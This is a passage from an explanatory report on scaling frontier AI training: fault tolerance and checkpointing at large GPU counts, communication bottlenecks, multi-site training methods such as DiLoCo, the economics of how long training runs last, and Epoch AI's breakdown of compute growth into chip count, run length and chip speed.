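The critical batch size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it directly on models with one and seven billion parameters, and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. Developers can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later. In a test on the smaller model, this took 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss. Meta did something similar with Llama 3.1 405B. It started with four million tokens per batch, then doubled this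 to eight million early on and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens of training.

### Failures

In synchronous training, all chips must finish a step before any starts the next, so one failed chip stops the whole run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. That is one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years, so individual chips are reliable, but a cluster has so many that some part of it fails several times a day.

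If the rate per GPU stays the same, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 6.1 times as many interruptions, or one every half hour. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, estimates one interruption every 18 minutes at that size. It also reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in an earlier job on about 32,000 GPUs, which would mean one every 50 minutes at 100,000. The difference matters because the study found that a full restart takes up to ten minutes at this scale.

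| Basis of the estimate | Time between interruptions at 100,000 GPUs | Time left for training if each restart takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs | 50 minutes | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 44% |

About 78% of the unexpected interruptions to Llama 3.1 405B's training had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, most often faults in a GPU or its memory. Software and people also cause interruptions. Wan and colleagues found that 17% of incidents across all of ByteDance's language-model training jobs over three months were deliberate restarts to change code or data.

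The hardest faults to find are silent ones, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without an error message. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions with numerical causes came from just seven servers, and finding them took several hours to several days. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, says silent errors can be expected to affect training every week or two at that scale.

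The basic protection against failures is checkpointing, in which the cluster regularly saves the parameters and optimiser state. After a failure, it reloads the last copy and repeats the steps since then. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but takes more time. If a save stops training for *s* seconds, failures come every *F* seconds and the interval between saves is *T*, the share of time lost is about *s*/*T* + *T*/(2*F*), because a failure comes on average halfway through an interval. The best interval is √(2*sF*). With ten-second saves and a failure every three hours, a cluster should save about every eight minutes and will lose 4% of its time, not counting restarts. With a failure every half hour, it should save about every three minutes, and the loss rises to 11%.

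ByteDance largely avoids this trade-off by saving after every step, which takes less than 0.9% of training time. Its system spreads backup copies over machines that are unlikely to fail together, so a restart does not depend on slow remote storage. It also keeps spare machines tested and ready, and removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of searching for the exact fault while thousands of GPUs sit idle. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

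At 100,000 GPUs, restarting after a fault becomes the bottleneck. Meta's software took 17 seconds to set up the connections between 16,000 GPUs, but about 200 seconds for 98,000. In Salpekar and colleagues' study, only the replica with the fault restarts while the others keep training. The repaired replica copies the latest parameters from a healthy one during a step and contributes a gradient of zero at the end of that step. It then receives the same update as the other replicas and takes part fully in the next step.

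Meta tested this once at full size, on 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each. By the study's calculation, each failure would stall the whole cluster for three minutes instead of ten, and 11 replicas would keep training for the remaining seven minutes of the repair. With a failure every 18 minutes, effective training time would rise from 44% to 80%. In the test, the cluster stalled for longer, about three minutes after the failure and another 100 seconds when the replica returned, which would reduce effective training time to about 72%. The three-minute total appears to depend on two later fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale.

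Losing replicas also changes the amount of text in each step, which might harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs with models that use three billion parameters per token. Even when they removed three replicas at a time for thousands of steps, the loss fluctuated for a while, then returned to normal.

Google used a related method to train Gemini 2.5, which had hardware interruptions several times an hour. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system drops the affected slice of chips and continues with the rest at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption delays training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the whole job had to wait for replacement machines. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each share of the data to several groups of chips, so that if one group fails, another can supply its work. In simulations of up to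 600,000 GPUs, training took 40% to 50% less time than with conventional replication. The method also requires two to three times as much computation, so it makes sense only where restarts would otherwise take up most of the run.

### Measured losses from communication

Fernandez and colleagues measured how communication slows training on up to 2,048 H100s. They trained Llama 2-style models with one billion to 70 billion parameters and timed 50 steps after ten warm-up steps. In their main experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model using only full sharding, with each GPU processing two sequences of 4,096 tokens. Work per GPU stayed constant as the cluster grew, so perfect scaling would have kept speed per GPU constant too.

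With up to 128 GPUs, most communication took place while the GPUs were calculating, so it added little delay. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, speed per GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips did only ten times as much work. The slowdown came from collecting parameters and gradients, which full sharding requires. The software passes this data around a ring of GPUs, so delays grow with the number of GPUs, while the calculation time that can overlap with them stays the same. Power use per GPU fell by just 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, because GPUs still draw a lot of power while waiting.

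Combining methods recovered most of the loss. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs raised throughput by 53%. If the two measurements are directly comparable, that restores speed per GPU to about 96% of its level at 128 GPUs. Splitting each matrix across two or four GPUs reduces the groups that exchange parameters to a half or a quarter of the size. The 37% loss was therefore due to a poor layout for that cluster, and the model was also small for so many chips. Llama 3.1 405B ran at 41% utilisation on eight times as many GPUs.

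Faster chips make communication harder to hide behind computation. In a comparison using the best layout for each chip, utilisation fell from 60% on A100s to 41% on H100s. The H100s were about 2.2 times as fast, although their peak speed is 3.2 times as high. Communication speeds rose less than peak speed between those generations, with a server's network speed doubling and NVLink becoming 1.5 times as fast.

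### A theoretical ceiling

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ask how large a three-month run could become before moving data seriously slows it. Nobody can test that directly, so they simulate a simplified language model and search for the layout that trains it fastest on a given cluster. They assume about 20 training tokens per parameter and their slow rule for the critical batch size. They set the limit at the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

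For H100s in ordinary eight-GPU servers, the limit is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for models that use all their parameters for every token, and 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. The lower limit is 40 times Grok 4's estimated training compute. A run of that size would need about 6.5 million H100s for three months at 40% utilisation. If the compute used in the largest runs grew 5× a year from Grok 4, it would reach the lower limit in late 2027.

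Bandwidth sets this first limit, which a developer can exceed by accepting lower utilisation. A second limit, of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, comes from delay, which more chips cannot reduce. The simulated model has 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Starting a calculation and sending its result takes at least nine microseconds, so a training step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion such steps. At four million tokens per step, the model could be trained on 8.6 × 10^15 tokens, enough for 4.3 × 10^14 parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP.

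Better hardware or larger batches would raise the ceiling, as the simulations for H100s show.

| Change to the baseline | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both of these | 5 × 10^31 |
| Faster growth of the critical batch size, as DeepSeek found | 3 × 10^33 |

The batch assumption matters more than any change to the hardware. Achievable compute grows roughly with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so wider and shallower models would also help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the DeepSeek case rather optimistic, and they found little research on how far models can trade depth for width. Their simulation also leaves out failures, so all its limits are too high. However, Blackwell racks already connect 72 GPUs by NVLink instead of eight, which goes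 part of the way towards the third row of the table.

### Training across several sites

A developer without room for all its chips in one place can put replicas in different buildings or cities. Google did this for Gemini Ultra in 2023, with model parallelism inside each large group of TPUs and data parallelism between groups in several data centres. It trained Gemini 2.5 the same way, on multiple pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, and both runs were fully synchronous.

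*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 93% effective training progress for Gemini 2.5 and 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. These figures account for time lost to failures and recovery, so they would not reflect any slowdown that distance caused in every step.

Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs is better evidence on speed, at least for short distances. The chips were in four nearby buildings, and a message between buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack. Each replica stayed inside one building, so only gradients crossed between buildings. The GPUs sustained about 450 TFLOP/s each, or 45% of their peak, which is more than the GPUs training Llama 3.1 405B sustained in a single building. The models and software differ, so the comparison cannot isolate how much distance slowed training, but the slowdown was clearly not large.

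Over longer distances, capacity is a bigger problem than delay. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, while Meta's training steps took around 20 seconds. But if four sites trained a model with two trillion parameters and exchanged 16-bit gradients, each site would have to receive about 6 TB per step. Spread evenly over 20 seconds, that is 2,400 gigabits per second.

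DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces this traffic by having sites communicate less often. Each site trains its own replica for a set number of steps and then sends the total change in its parameters. The system averages these changes and applies them with some momentum from earlier rounds. Exchanging every 100 steps would cut the average traffic in the example to 24 gigabits per second. The model may be worse, however, because changes that sites made independently may not combine well. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's main limitation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review, cites evidence that the method works better as models grow and sometimes beats ordinary data parallelism.

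*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, gives the most detailed recent results. In its method, the sites do not wait for one another. At each step, a central program collects one of the model's 24 fragments from whichever sites are ready, merges the copies and sends the result back while training continues. This needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of data parallelism. A model with five billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. Models with up to nine billion parameters also performed about as well as they did with ordinary training.

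In one experiment, Google added chips in distant locations for half of a run's computation. When the number of chips doubled, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time, which is what perfect use of the extra chips would give. Ordinary data parallelism took 102%, because transferring the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients over long distances cancelled out the gain. With four times the chips, Decoupled DiLoCo took 62% of the original time and data parallelism took 80%.

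The paper's headline result comes from simulations of 1.2 million chips, in which Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can drop failed chips. Each simulated chip failed once a year on average, almost six times the rate of interruptions per GPU when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. At Meta's rate, it would take about seven million GPUs to produce as many failures as the simulated cluster. In the simulation of 150,000 chips, which had as many failures as about 870,000 GPUs would at Meta's rate, Decoupled DiLoCo's lead was smaller, at 98% to 88%.

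These tests used at most thousands of real chips, and the models were small by frontier standards. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a related method for training models with more than 100 billion parameters over slow connections. Its developers believed this was the largest such training at the time. The documented multi-site runs for the largest models still use synchronous data parallelism over fast private networks.

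## How long do training runs last, and why not longer?

Frontier training runs have been getting 40% to 50% longer each year, doubling in length every 20 to 25 months. Epoch AI estimates growth of 1.53× a year since 2018 for models among the ten largest at release (10th to 90th percentile range 1.37× to 1.71×). For language models among the five largest since 2020, it finds 1.4× a year (90% confidence interval 1.3× to 1.5×), based on 38 models. A simple economic argument suggests that runs should stop lengthening at around nine months to a year, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods.

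Data on the length of training runs are limited. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open model releases and found only two that met their standard for disclosing how long development took. Some of the others gave GPU-hours but not the dates or the stages of training those hours covered. Developers of closed models usually publish even less, so many of the run lengths used to measure these trends are estimates by outsiders.

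### What a longer run costs

A developer who trains for twice as long gets twice the training compute from the same chips. A longer run needs no new building, larger power supply or bigger network, so it is the cheapest option when chips are scarce or the next data centre is a year away. Extra chips also bring diminishing returns once the batch reaches its critical size, whereas a developer who trains for longer can keep the same batch size and take more steps.

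For a developer that owns its chips, the main drawback of a training run is that it keeps them from other work. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would probably have tied up around half of them for three months, which Josh You said "would be pretty irresponsible".

Final training runs account for only a small part of a developer's research computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final runs of released models. OpenAI could therefore have made a final run larger without making it longer, by moving chips from experiments.

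### The best length for a fixed finish date

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derived a limit on run length from the choice of when to start training. A developer wants to finish a model by a certain date and has a fixed sum to spend on chips. If it starts later, the same money buys faster chips, but less time is left for training.

Suppose that chip performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate *g*. Money spent at time *S* then buys computing speed in proportion to e^(*gS*), and a run that lasts from *S* until the finish date *T* performs a total amount of compute proportional to

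**e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)**

If the developer delays the start by a short time *d*, the chips are faster by a fraction *gd*, but the run is shorter by a fraction *d*/(*T* − *S*). As long as the run would last longer than 1/*g*, the gain in speed is larger than the loss of time, so waiting pays. Once it would last less than 1/*g*, waiting costs more than it brings. The best length is therefore

***T* − *S* = 1/*g***

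The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In Epoch AI's later update of the calculation, performance per dollar grows 1.35× a year. Since ln 1.35 is 0.30, the best length is 1/0.30, or 3.3 years, so progress in chips alone would hardly limit how long training runs last.

Training algorithms improve much faster. By Epoch AI's estimate, the compute needed to reach a given result falls by a factor of three each year. If a developer has to settle on its algorithms when the run begins, waiting brings better algorithms as well as better chips. The two growth factors multiply, so their continuous rates add:

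***g* = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40 per year**

The best length is then 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because of uncertainty about the pace of algorithmic progress, which it puts at 2× to 6× a year. With chip progress held at 1.35× a year, the best length is 12 months at the lower rate and 5.7 months at the higher. The rate of chip progress matters less. Using Epoch AI's figure for growth in performance per dollar since 2023, 1.49× a year, shortens the best length only from 8.6 to 8.0 months.

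The 8.6-month limit maximises effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A run that started earlier would perform more operations by the same finish date, up to a length of 3.3 years, but it would produce a worse model because its algorithms would be older.

The maximum is also quite flat at *g* = 1.40, so runs somewhat shorter or longer than the optimum get nearly as much effective compute by the same finish date.

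| Run length | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A developer who trains for six months or for a year gives up only 6%, so even a small advantage from using fewer chip-months would justify a run well short of the limit.

### Growing budgets

Developers' growing budgets are another reason to wait. Sevilla and colleagues calculated in 2022 that spending on chips for the largest runs was rising about 2.8× a year. The first column of results below uses their original rates, with chips improving 1.32× a year and algorithms 1.72×. The second uses the newer rates of 1.35× for chips and 3× for algorithms, and keeps 2.8× for budgets.

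| What grows while the developer waits | Best length, 2022 rates | Best length, newer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 43 months | 40 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months | 9.0 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months | 4.9 months |
| All three, with new chips joining during the run | 10.2 months | 6.6 months |

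The old rate of algorithmic progress came from image recognition, where efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that this rate was too low, and revising it to 3× accounts for almost all the difference between the two columns.

The last row is for a developer who buys more chips as money comes in and adds them to a run already under way, so the start need not wait until the whole budget is available. If algorithms did not improve, growing budgets would then have no effect on the best length, which would return to 43 or 40 months. Epoch AI leaves budgets out of its 8.6-month figure for this reason.

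But budgets still matter when algorithms improve, as Sevilla and colleagues showed with a case they added in May 2026. If most of the money arrives late, most of the computing happens late too, whenever the run begins. Starting early then adds little compute and commits the whole run to older algorithms. At the newer rates, the best length is 6.6 months, two months less than Epoch AI's figure. This result assumes that all the new money goes into one run, which is unlikely for a company with other uses for its chips.

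### Do developers face this trade-off?

Although no developer has to finish on a particular day, Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition has much the same effect as a fixed date. Suppose two developers with equal budgets both finish in January 2028, one after training for 24 months and the other after 8.6. By the table above, the one that started later has more than twice as much effective compute, even if neither planned for that date. With many developers starting at different times, the strongest model in any given quarter will tend to come from a run close to the best length.

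The assumption that chips improve smoothly is harder to defend. New generations come out every year or two, so a developer planning a three-month run usually gains no hardware speed by waiting another month. This weakens the argument, but algorithms contribute almost four-fifths of *g*, so even with no progress in chips the limit would be 10.9 months.

Developers can add chips during a run. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open 32-billion-parameter language model that was trained on 512 H100s for the first 9.5 days of its main training phase and on 1,024 for the next 35 days. Changing the algorithms is harder because the model's basic structure is difficult to alter once training has begun, but developers can more easily change other parts of the method. Meta, for example, changed the batch size and sequence length while training Llama 3.1 405B. If developers could apply half of algorithmic progress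 (on a logarithmic scale) to runs already under way, the limit would rise from 8.6 to about 14 months.

The argument also assumes that the developer buys its chips. A developer that rents a small part of a cloud provider's capacity pays by the chip-hour, so using twice as many chips for half the time costs about the same. It does best to wait and then train briefly on as many chips as it can use before communication between them slows the run. A developer that owns its chips can use them for other work or rent them out after the run, so buying chips for a short run is less wasteful than the argument implies.

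*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 Epoch AI mentorship programme with Harvard students, tested the model on 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, exceeding only the shortest of the model's limits, which was 5.4 months with the rates used at the time. However, developers did not seem to be making the trade-off that the model describes. The average run used a GPU that was 2.5 years old and gave about half as much performance per dollar as the best one available. If developers were giving up training time for better hardware, shorter runs should have used more cost-effective chips than longer ones from the same year, but they did not. Members of EleutherAI, a group of AI researchers who work in the open, said that progress was too unpredictable to plan around in this way.

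The same pattern held for runs above 10^20 FLOP, but GPT-3 used 3,000 times as much compute, so the test provides little evidence about how frontier developers choose the length of a run. It does show that the calculation poorly describes how most people plan a run. The calculation can still hold as an upper bound, because a developer in a hurry would train for less time than the calculated length.

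In a later comment on the test, an Epoch AI researcher similarly said that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. The researcher still expected training runs to last no more than about a year while chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

That commercial pressure has grown. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average from 2022 to 2024, every 120 days in the next period, and every 51 days in the current period of AI agents, which began in 2025. Training is also only part of the time it takes to release a model. GPT-4 came out 218 days after its training ended, so a developer that trains for nine months may need well over a year to get from the start of training to a product.

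### When would runs reach the limit?

Epoch AI has published two estimates of when training runs will reach their maximum length. The first assumes a limit of 8.6 months, which the trend for frontier language models reaches in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The second, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, assumes a limit of one year and estimates March 2029.

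The higher limit accounts for only about half of the 22 months between those dates. If run lengths grew 1.4× a year, they would take one more year to go from 8.6 months to 12, so they would reach the higher limit in May 2028. The other ten months come from a difference in method. The earlier of the two dates is based on a trend fitted directly to run lengths. For the later one, Epoch AI fitted one trend to the training compute of 42 frontier language models and another to the compute that the chips used to train 19 of them could have provided in a full year. The two trends meet when a training run would last a year.

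This indirect method implies that runs lengthen slightly faster than on the direct trend, at 1.5× a year, but from a lower starting point. A typical frontier run in May 2027 would then last 5.7 months rather than 8.6.

Epoch AI gives two 90% intervals for the later date, February 2028 to November 2030 and 2026 to 2036. The wider one seems more realistic for a trend based on 19 models. Both dates also assume exponential growth. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues thought, from a handful of cases, that run lengths were growing linearly, in which case runs would take longer to reach either limit. If developers accepted three-year runs, the trend would not reach that limit until 2031.

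### Growth with run length fixed

Training compute in Epoch AI's sample grew 4.8× a year. If every run had lasted one year, compute would have grown 3.2× a year (90% confidence interval 2.3× to 4.3×), because only the number and speed of the chips would have changed. Epoch AI expects growth to slow to about this rate when runs stop getting longer, unless developers expand their clusters faster.

| | Runs keep lengthening | Run length fixed |
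|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 4.8× | 3.2× |
| Time for a tenfold increase | 18 months | 24 months |
| Growth over five years | 2,500× | 340× |

To stay at 4.8×, developers would have to increase the computing power of their training clusters by an extra factor of 1.5 every year. Epoch AI doubts they could do so for long. It estimates that the computing power behind frontier runs grows about 2.4× a year, almost the same as the 2.3× growth in the world's stock of NVIDIA computing power. Faster growth would require frontier runs to use a rising share of all chips. The 2.4× figure is also near the bottom of the interval for fixed-length runs, so the slowdown could be sharper than the central estimate.

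In Epoch AI's calculation, runs lengthen at a steady rate and then abruptly stop getting longer. A gradual slowdown is more likely, because the gain from extending a run shrinks well before the limit. For a fixed finish date and *g* = 1.40, extending a run from three months to six raises effective compute by 41%, while extending it from six months to 8.6 adds only another 6%.

### Have runs kept getting longer?

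If the direct trend had continued, a typical frontier run would last about 7.5 months in December 2026. If the indirect trend had continued, it would last 4.8 months. The few large runs with a known or estimated length are all shorter than that, and their lengths show no clear increase since GPT-4.

GPT-3 trained for an estimated two weeks. GPT-4 took six or seven times as long, training for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100s, according to leaked data that SemiAnalysis studied and Transformer reported. Llama 3.1 405B took 67 to 75 days in 2024, and Grok 4 took between 51 and 102 days in 2025, depending on how many chips xAI used. Among these few models, training runs did not clearly get longer after GPT-4.

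Open models from 2025 fit the same range, though they used far less compute than frontier models. *Olmo 3* took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a 70-billion-parameter model from a Swiss supercomputing centre, estimates that training takes about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs once the system is working properly. The main run used around six million GPU-hours, which would take 61 days on that many GPUs without overheads.

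Larger data centres have reduced the need for long runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do the work of about 70 GPT-4 runs in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. A developer using the whole site for one run could therefore use about 70 times GPT-4's compute in the same time.

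Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. After pretraining, the long first phase on general text, they increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the approaches that succeed. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that later training alone produced 18 months of gains. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's next fully retrained base model after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) was GPT-5.5 (April 2026). That 14-month gap is long enough for a very long pretraining run, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did one.

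xAI has taken a similar approach. Its Grok 4.5 was already in private testing in June 2026 while reinforcement learning continued to improve it, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. Elon Musk planned frequent further releases.

With such models, it is unclear when a run ends. If all the later training on GPT-4o counts as one run, that run lasted well over a year, but run lengths may have fallen if each release counts separately. Calendar time is also a poor guide to compute in these later phases, which can use far fewer chips. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs to make version 3.1. That added 38% to the training time but only about 8% to the GPU-hours.

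Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard still lists longer training as one of three sources of compute growth, alongside more chips and better chips, but gives no new rate for it. It is therefore uncertain whether the trend toward longer runs has held since 2025, and the little public evidence suggests it has weakened. Training compute still grew an estimated 25-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or about 4× a year. Almost all of that growth must have come from more and faster chips, because Grok 4's run was at most slightly longer than GPT-4's.

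## How much of the growth came from each factor?

Epoch AI attributes about 41% of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 to using more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. These are averages over dozens of models, and the split between any two models can be very different. Between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, for example, faster chips contributed the most and extra chips the least.

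### The breakdown since 2018

Epoch AI started with 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It left out models made by fine-tuning an existing one. For chip count and chip speed, it also dropped two models trained on more than one type of chip.

For each factor, it plotted the logarithm against the release date and fitted a straight line. A quantity that multiplies by the same amount every year follows a straight line on such a plot, and the slope gives its growth rate. For instance, a slope of 0.228 in base-ten logarithms means growth of 10^0.228, or 1.69×, a year.

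Epoch AI used the bootstrap to see how much the result depends on particular models. It drew 500 random samples from the list, with some models appearing several times in a sample and others not at all, and fitted the lines again to each sample. The table gives the median result and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
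|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 0.525 | 41% |
| Run length | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 0.425 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 0.344 | 27% |
| Product | 3.65× | | 1.294 | 100% |

The shares follow from the logarithms:

**share of a factor = logarithm of its growth ÷ sum of the logarithms of all three**

Chip count accounts for 0.525/1.294, or 41%, of the growth. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The ranges for chip count and run length overlap a good deal, so the two may have contributed about equally.

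If chip speed had stayed the same for five years while the other factors grew as they did, the largest runs would have ended up with 5.6 times less compute. Without growth in run length they would have had 8.4 times less, and without growth in chip count 14 times less. Chip speed's 27% share of the growth therefore doesn't mean that compute would have reached 73% of its actual level without faster chips.

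Where a developer had disclosed the number format, Epoch AI used the chip's peak throughput in that format. Otherwise it assumed 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, or a slower format for older chips without them. If a developer trained on H100s in FP8 without disclosing it, Epoch AI would have counted those chips at half their peak FP8 throughput and left the gain from FP8 out of the breakdown.

Chip speed jumps whenever developers move to a new generation rather than growing smoothly, so Epoch AI fitted a model with flat steps as well as a straight line. The yearly growth between the first and last steps did not differ significantly from the straight line's 1.41×.

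### Why the factors don't multiply to the measured growth

Training compute in the same set of models grew 4.17× a year, but the growth rates of the three factors multiply to only 3.65×. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of almost two.

The three growth rates do not multiply to the measured growth in training compute, mainly because of missing data. Some developers name their chips but not the length of the run, or give a length but no chip count. A model with a known chip and an unknown length counts towards the trend in chip speed but not the trend in run length, so each growth rate describes a somewhat different group of models. The breakdown also leaves out utilisation. If utilisation rose 1.1× a year, as a small sample suggests, including it would bring the product to 4.0×.

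Epoch AI also multiplied the three values together for each model where it knew all of them, and fitted a line to the results. The product grew 4.27× a year, slightly faster than compute itself, though the difference was not significant. Since the shortfall disappears in this calculation, which leaves out utilisation, it isn't evidence that utilisation rose.

The missing data still make the shares less certain. When straight-line fits use the same models, the factors' growth rates multiply to exactly the growth rate of their product, so at least one factor must have grown faster among the fully documented models than in its own larger sample. The published results don't show which one. The table shows what would happen if the whole difference, about 1.17× a year, came from a single factor.

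| Factor that grew faster | Chip count | Run length | Speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Run length | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| Speed per chip | 36% | 29% | 35% |

Chip count still contributes the most in two of these cases, though only narrowly in the last one. If run length accounts for the difference, it contributes more than chip count.

### Other cut-offs and starting years

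Epoch AI repeated the analysis for models that were among the five largest at release, and again for those among the 15 largest. The growth rates changed little, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest shift was in the top five, where the median share of growth from chip count rose from 40% to 48%.

A rough calculation for language models gives a similar result. For those among the five largest, training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI finds that runs lengthened 1.4× a year, which accounts for 21% of the growth. The remaining 3.6× a year must come from the number of chips, their speed and how well developers used them. If speed per chip grew 1.41× a year here too, the number of chips must have grown about 2.5× a year, accounting for 58% of the growth. That is an upper estimate, because it counts any rise in utilisation and any undisclosed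 move to FP8 as growth in the number of chips.

Starting the sample in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth of chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6× a year. The likely reason is the V100, which came out in mid-2017 with 16-bit tensor cores. The earlier start adds more models trained at 32 bits on older chips, so the trend includes more of the one-time gain from tensor cores. If the other two rates stayed the same, chip speed would account for 33% of growth instead of 27%.

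### Did clusters grow as fast as the largest runs?

Pilz and colleagues compared the growth of AI supercomputers with the speed that the largest training runs needed. To find the speed a run needed, they divided its training compute by its length and then by an assumed utilisation of 40%. Where the length was unknown, they estimated it from the trend in run lengths. They estimated when each run began by subtracting its length from the model's publication date, then compared the run with the clusters that existed at that time.

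The speed required by the largest runs grew 3.4× a year between 2019 and 2025, and the speed of the leading company-owned clusters grew 3.0×. The difference isn't statistically significant, because a gap at least this wide would appear about 18% of the time even if the true growth rates were the same (p = 0.18). Cluster speed growing 3.0× a year and runs lengthening 1.4× a year together give 4.2× annual growth in training compute, which matches the measured trend since 2018.

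Even if the difference is real, it has not been a pressing problem. The largest clusters had about ten times the speed that the largest runs needed, and at these rates the runs would take 18 years to catch up. A developer could also use that margin to grow its runs faster than its clusters for a while. At 4.17× a year, tenfold growth takes about 20 months.

The margin was much smaller for some record runs. In June 2024, the leading system in the data was a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s. Pilz and colleagues presume that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on this cluster or a sister cluster. The run used 16,384 chips, two-thirds of that number. Grok 4 may have used between half and all of the 200,000 chips at Colossus 1. The method also overstates the margin, because it rates each cluster at its speed in the fastest available 32-, 16- or 8-bit number format. For an H100 cluster that is FP8, which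 is twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic many developers were still using.

### Why chips improved faster in the cluster data

Speed per chip grew 1.6× a year in the cluster study, compared with 1.41× in Epoch AI's breakdown. Pilz and colleagues note that leading supercomputers mostly contain leading chips, while the general trend in 16-bit speed, which they put at 1.38× a year, also includes average chips. This can't fully explain the gap between 1.6× and 1.41×, because frontier models also run on leading chips.

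About half of the difference comes from who owned the clusters. The 1.6× figure includes government and university machines, some of which began the period with chips that were poor at 16-bit arithmetic. Among company-owned clusters, speed per chip grew 1.50× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.44× to 1.57×. That interval overlaps the range in the frontier-model data.

Google's chips probably explain some of the rest. The cluster data include fewer than 4% of Google's TPUs, but Google trained several frontier models on TPUs, which were often slower than the best NVIDIA chip at the time. PaLM, released in 2022, was trained on TPUs with lower peak performance than the A100, which came out in 2020. The sample's end date also matters because chips improve in steps. H100s supplied more than half of the performance in the cluster data by July 2024, so a sample that runs to March 2025 includes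 most of the jump to H100s.

A second breakdown uses the cluster figures for company-owned systems, each chip's fastest number format and the separate estimate of 1.4× for run length.

| Factor | Frontier models | Company-owned clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 1.69× (41%) | 1.83× (42%) |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× (27%) | 1.65× (35%) |
| Run length | 1.53× (33%) | 1.4× (23%) |
| Product | 3.65× | 4.2× |

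Chip count has the largest share in both columns, and that share is almost the same in each. Speed per chip and run length switch order, mainly because the right-hand column includes the gain from FP8 and uses the lower estimate for run length. Also, one column covers chips used in a run, while the other covers chips installed at a site.

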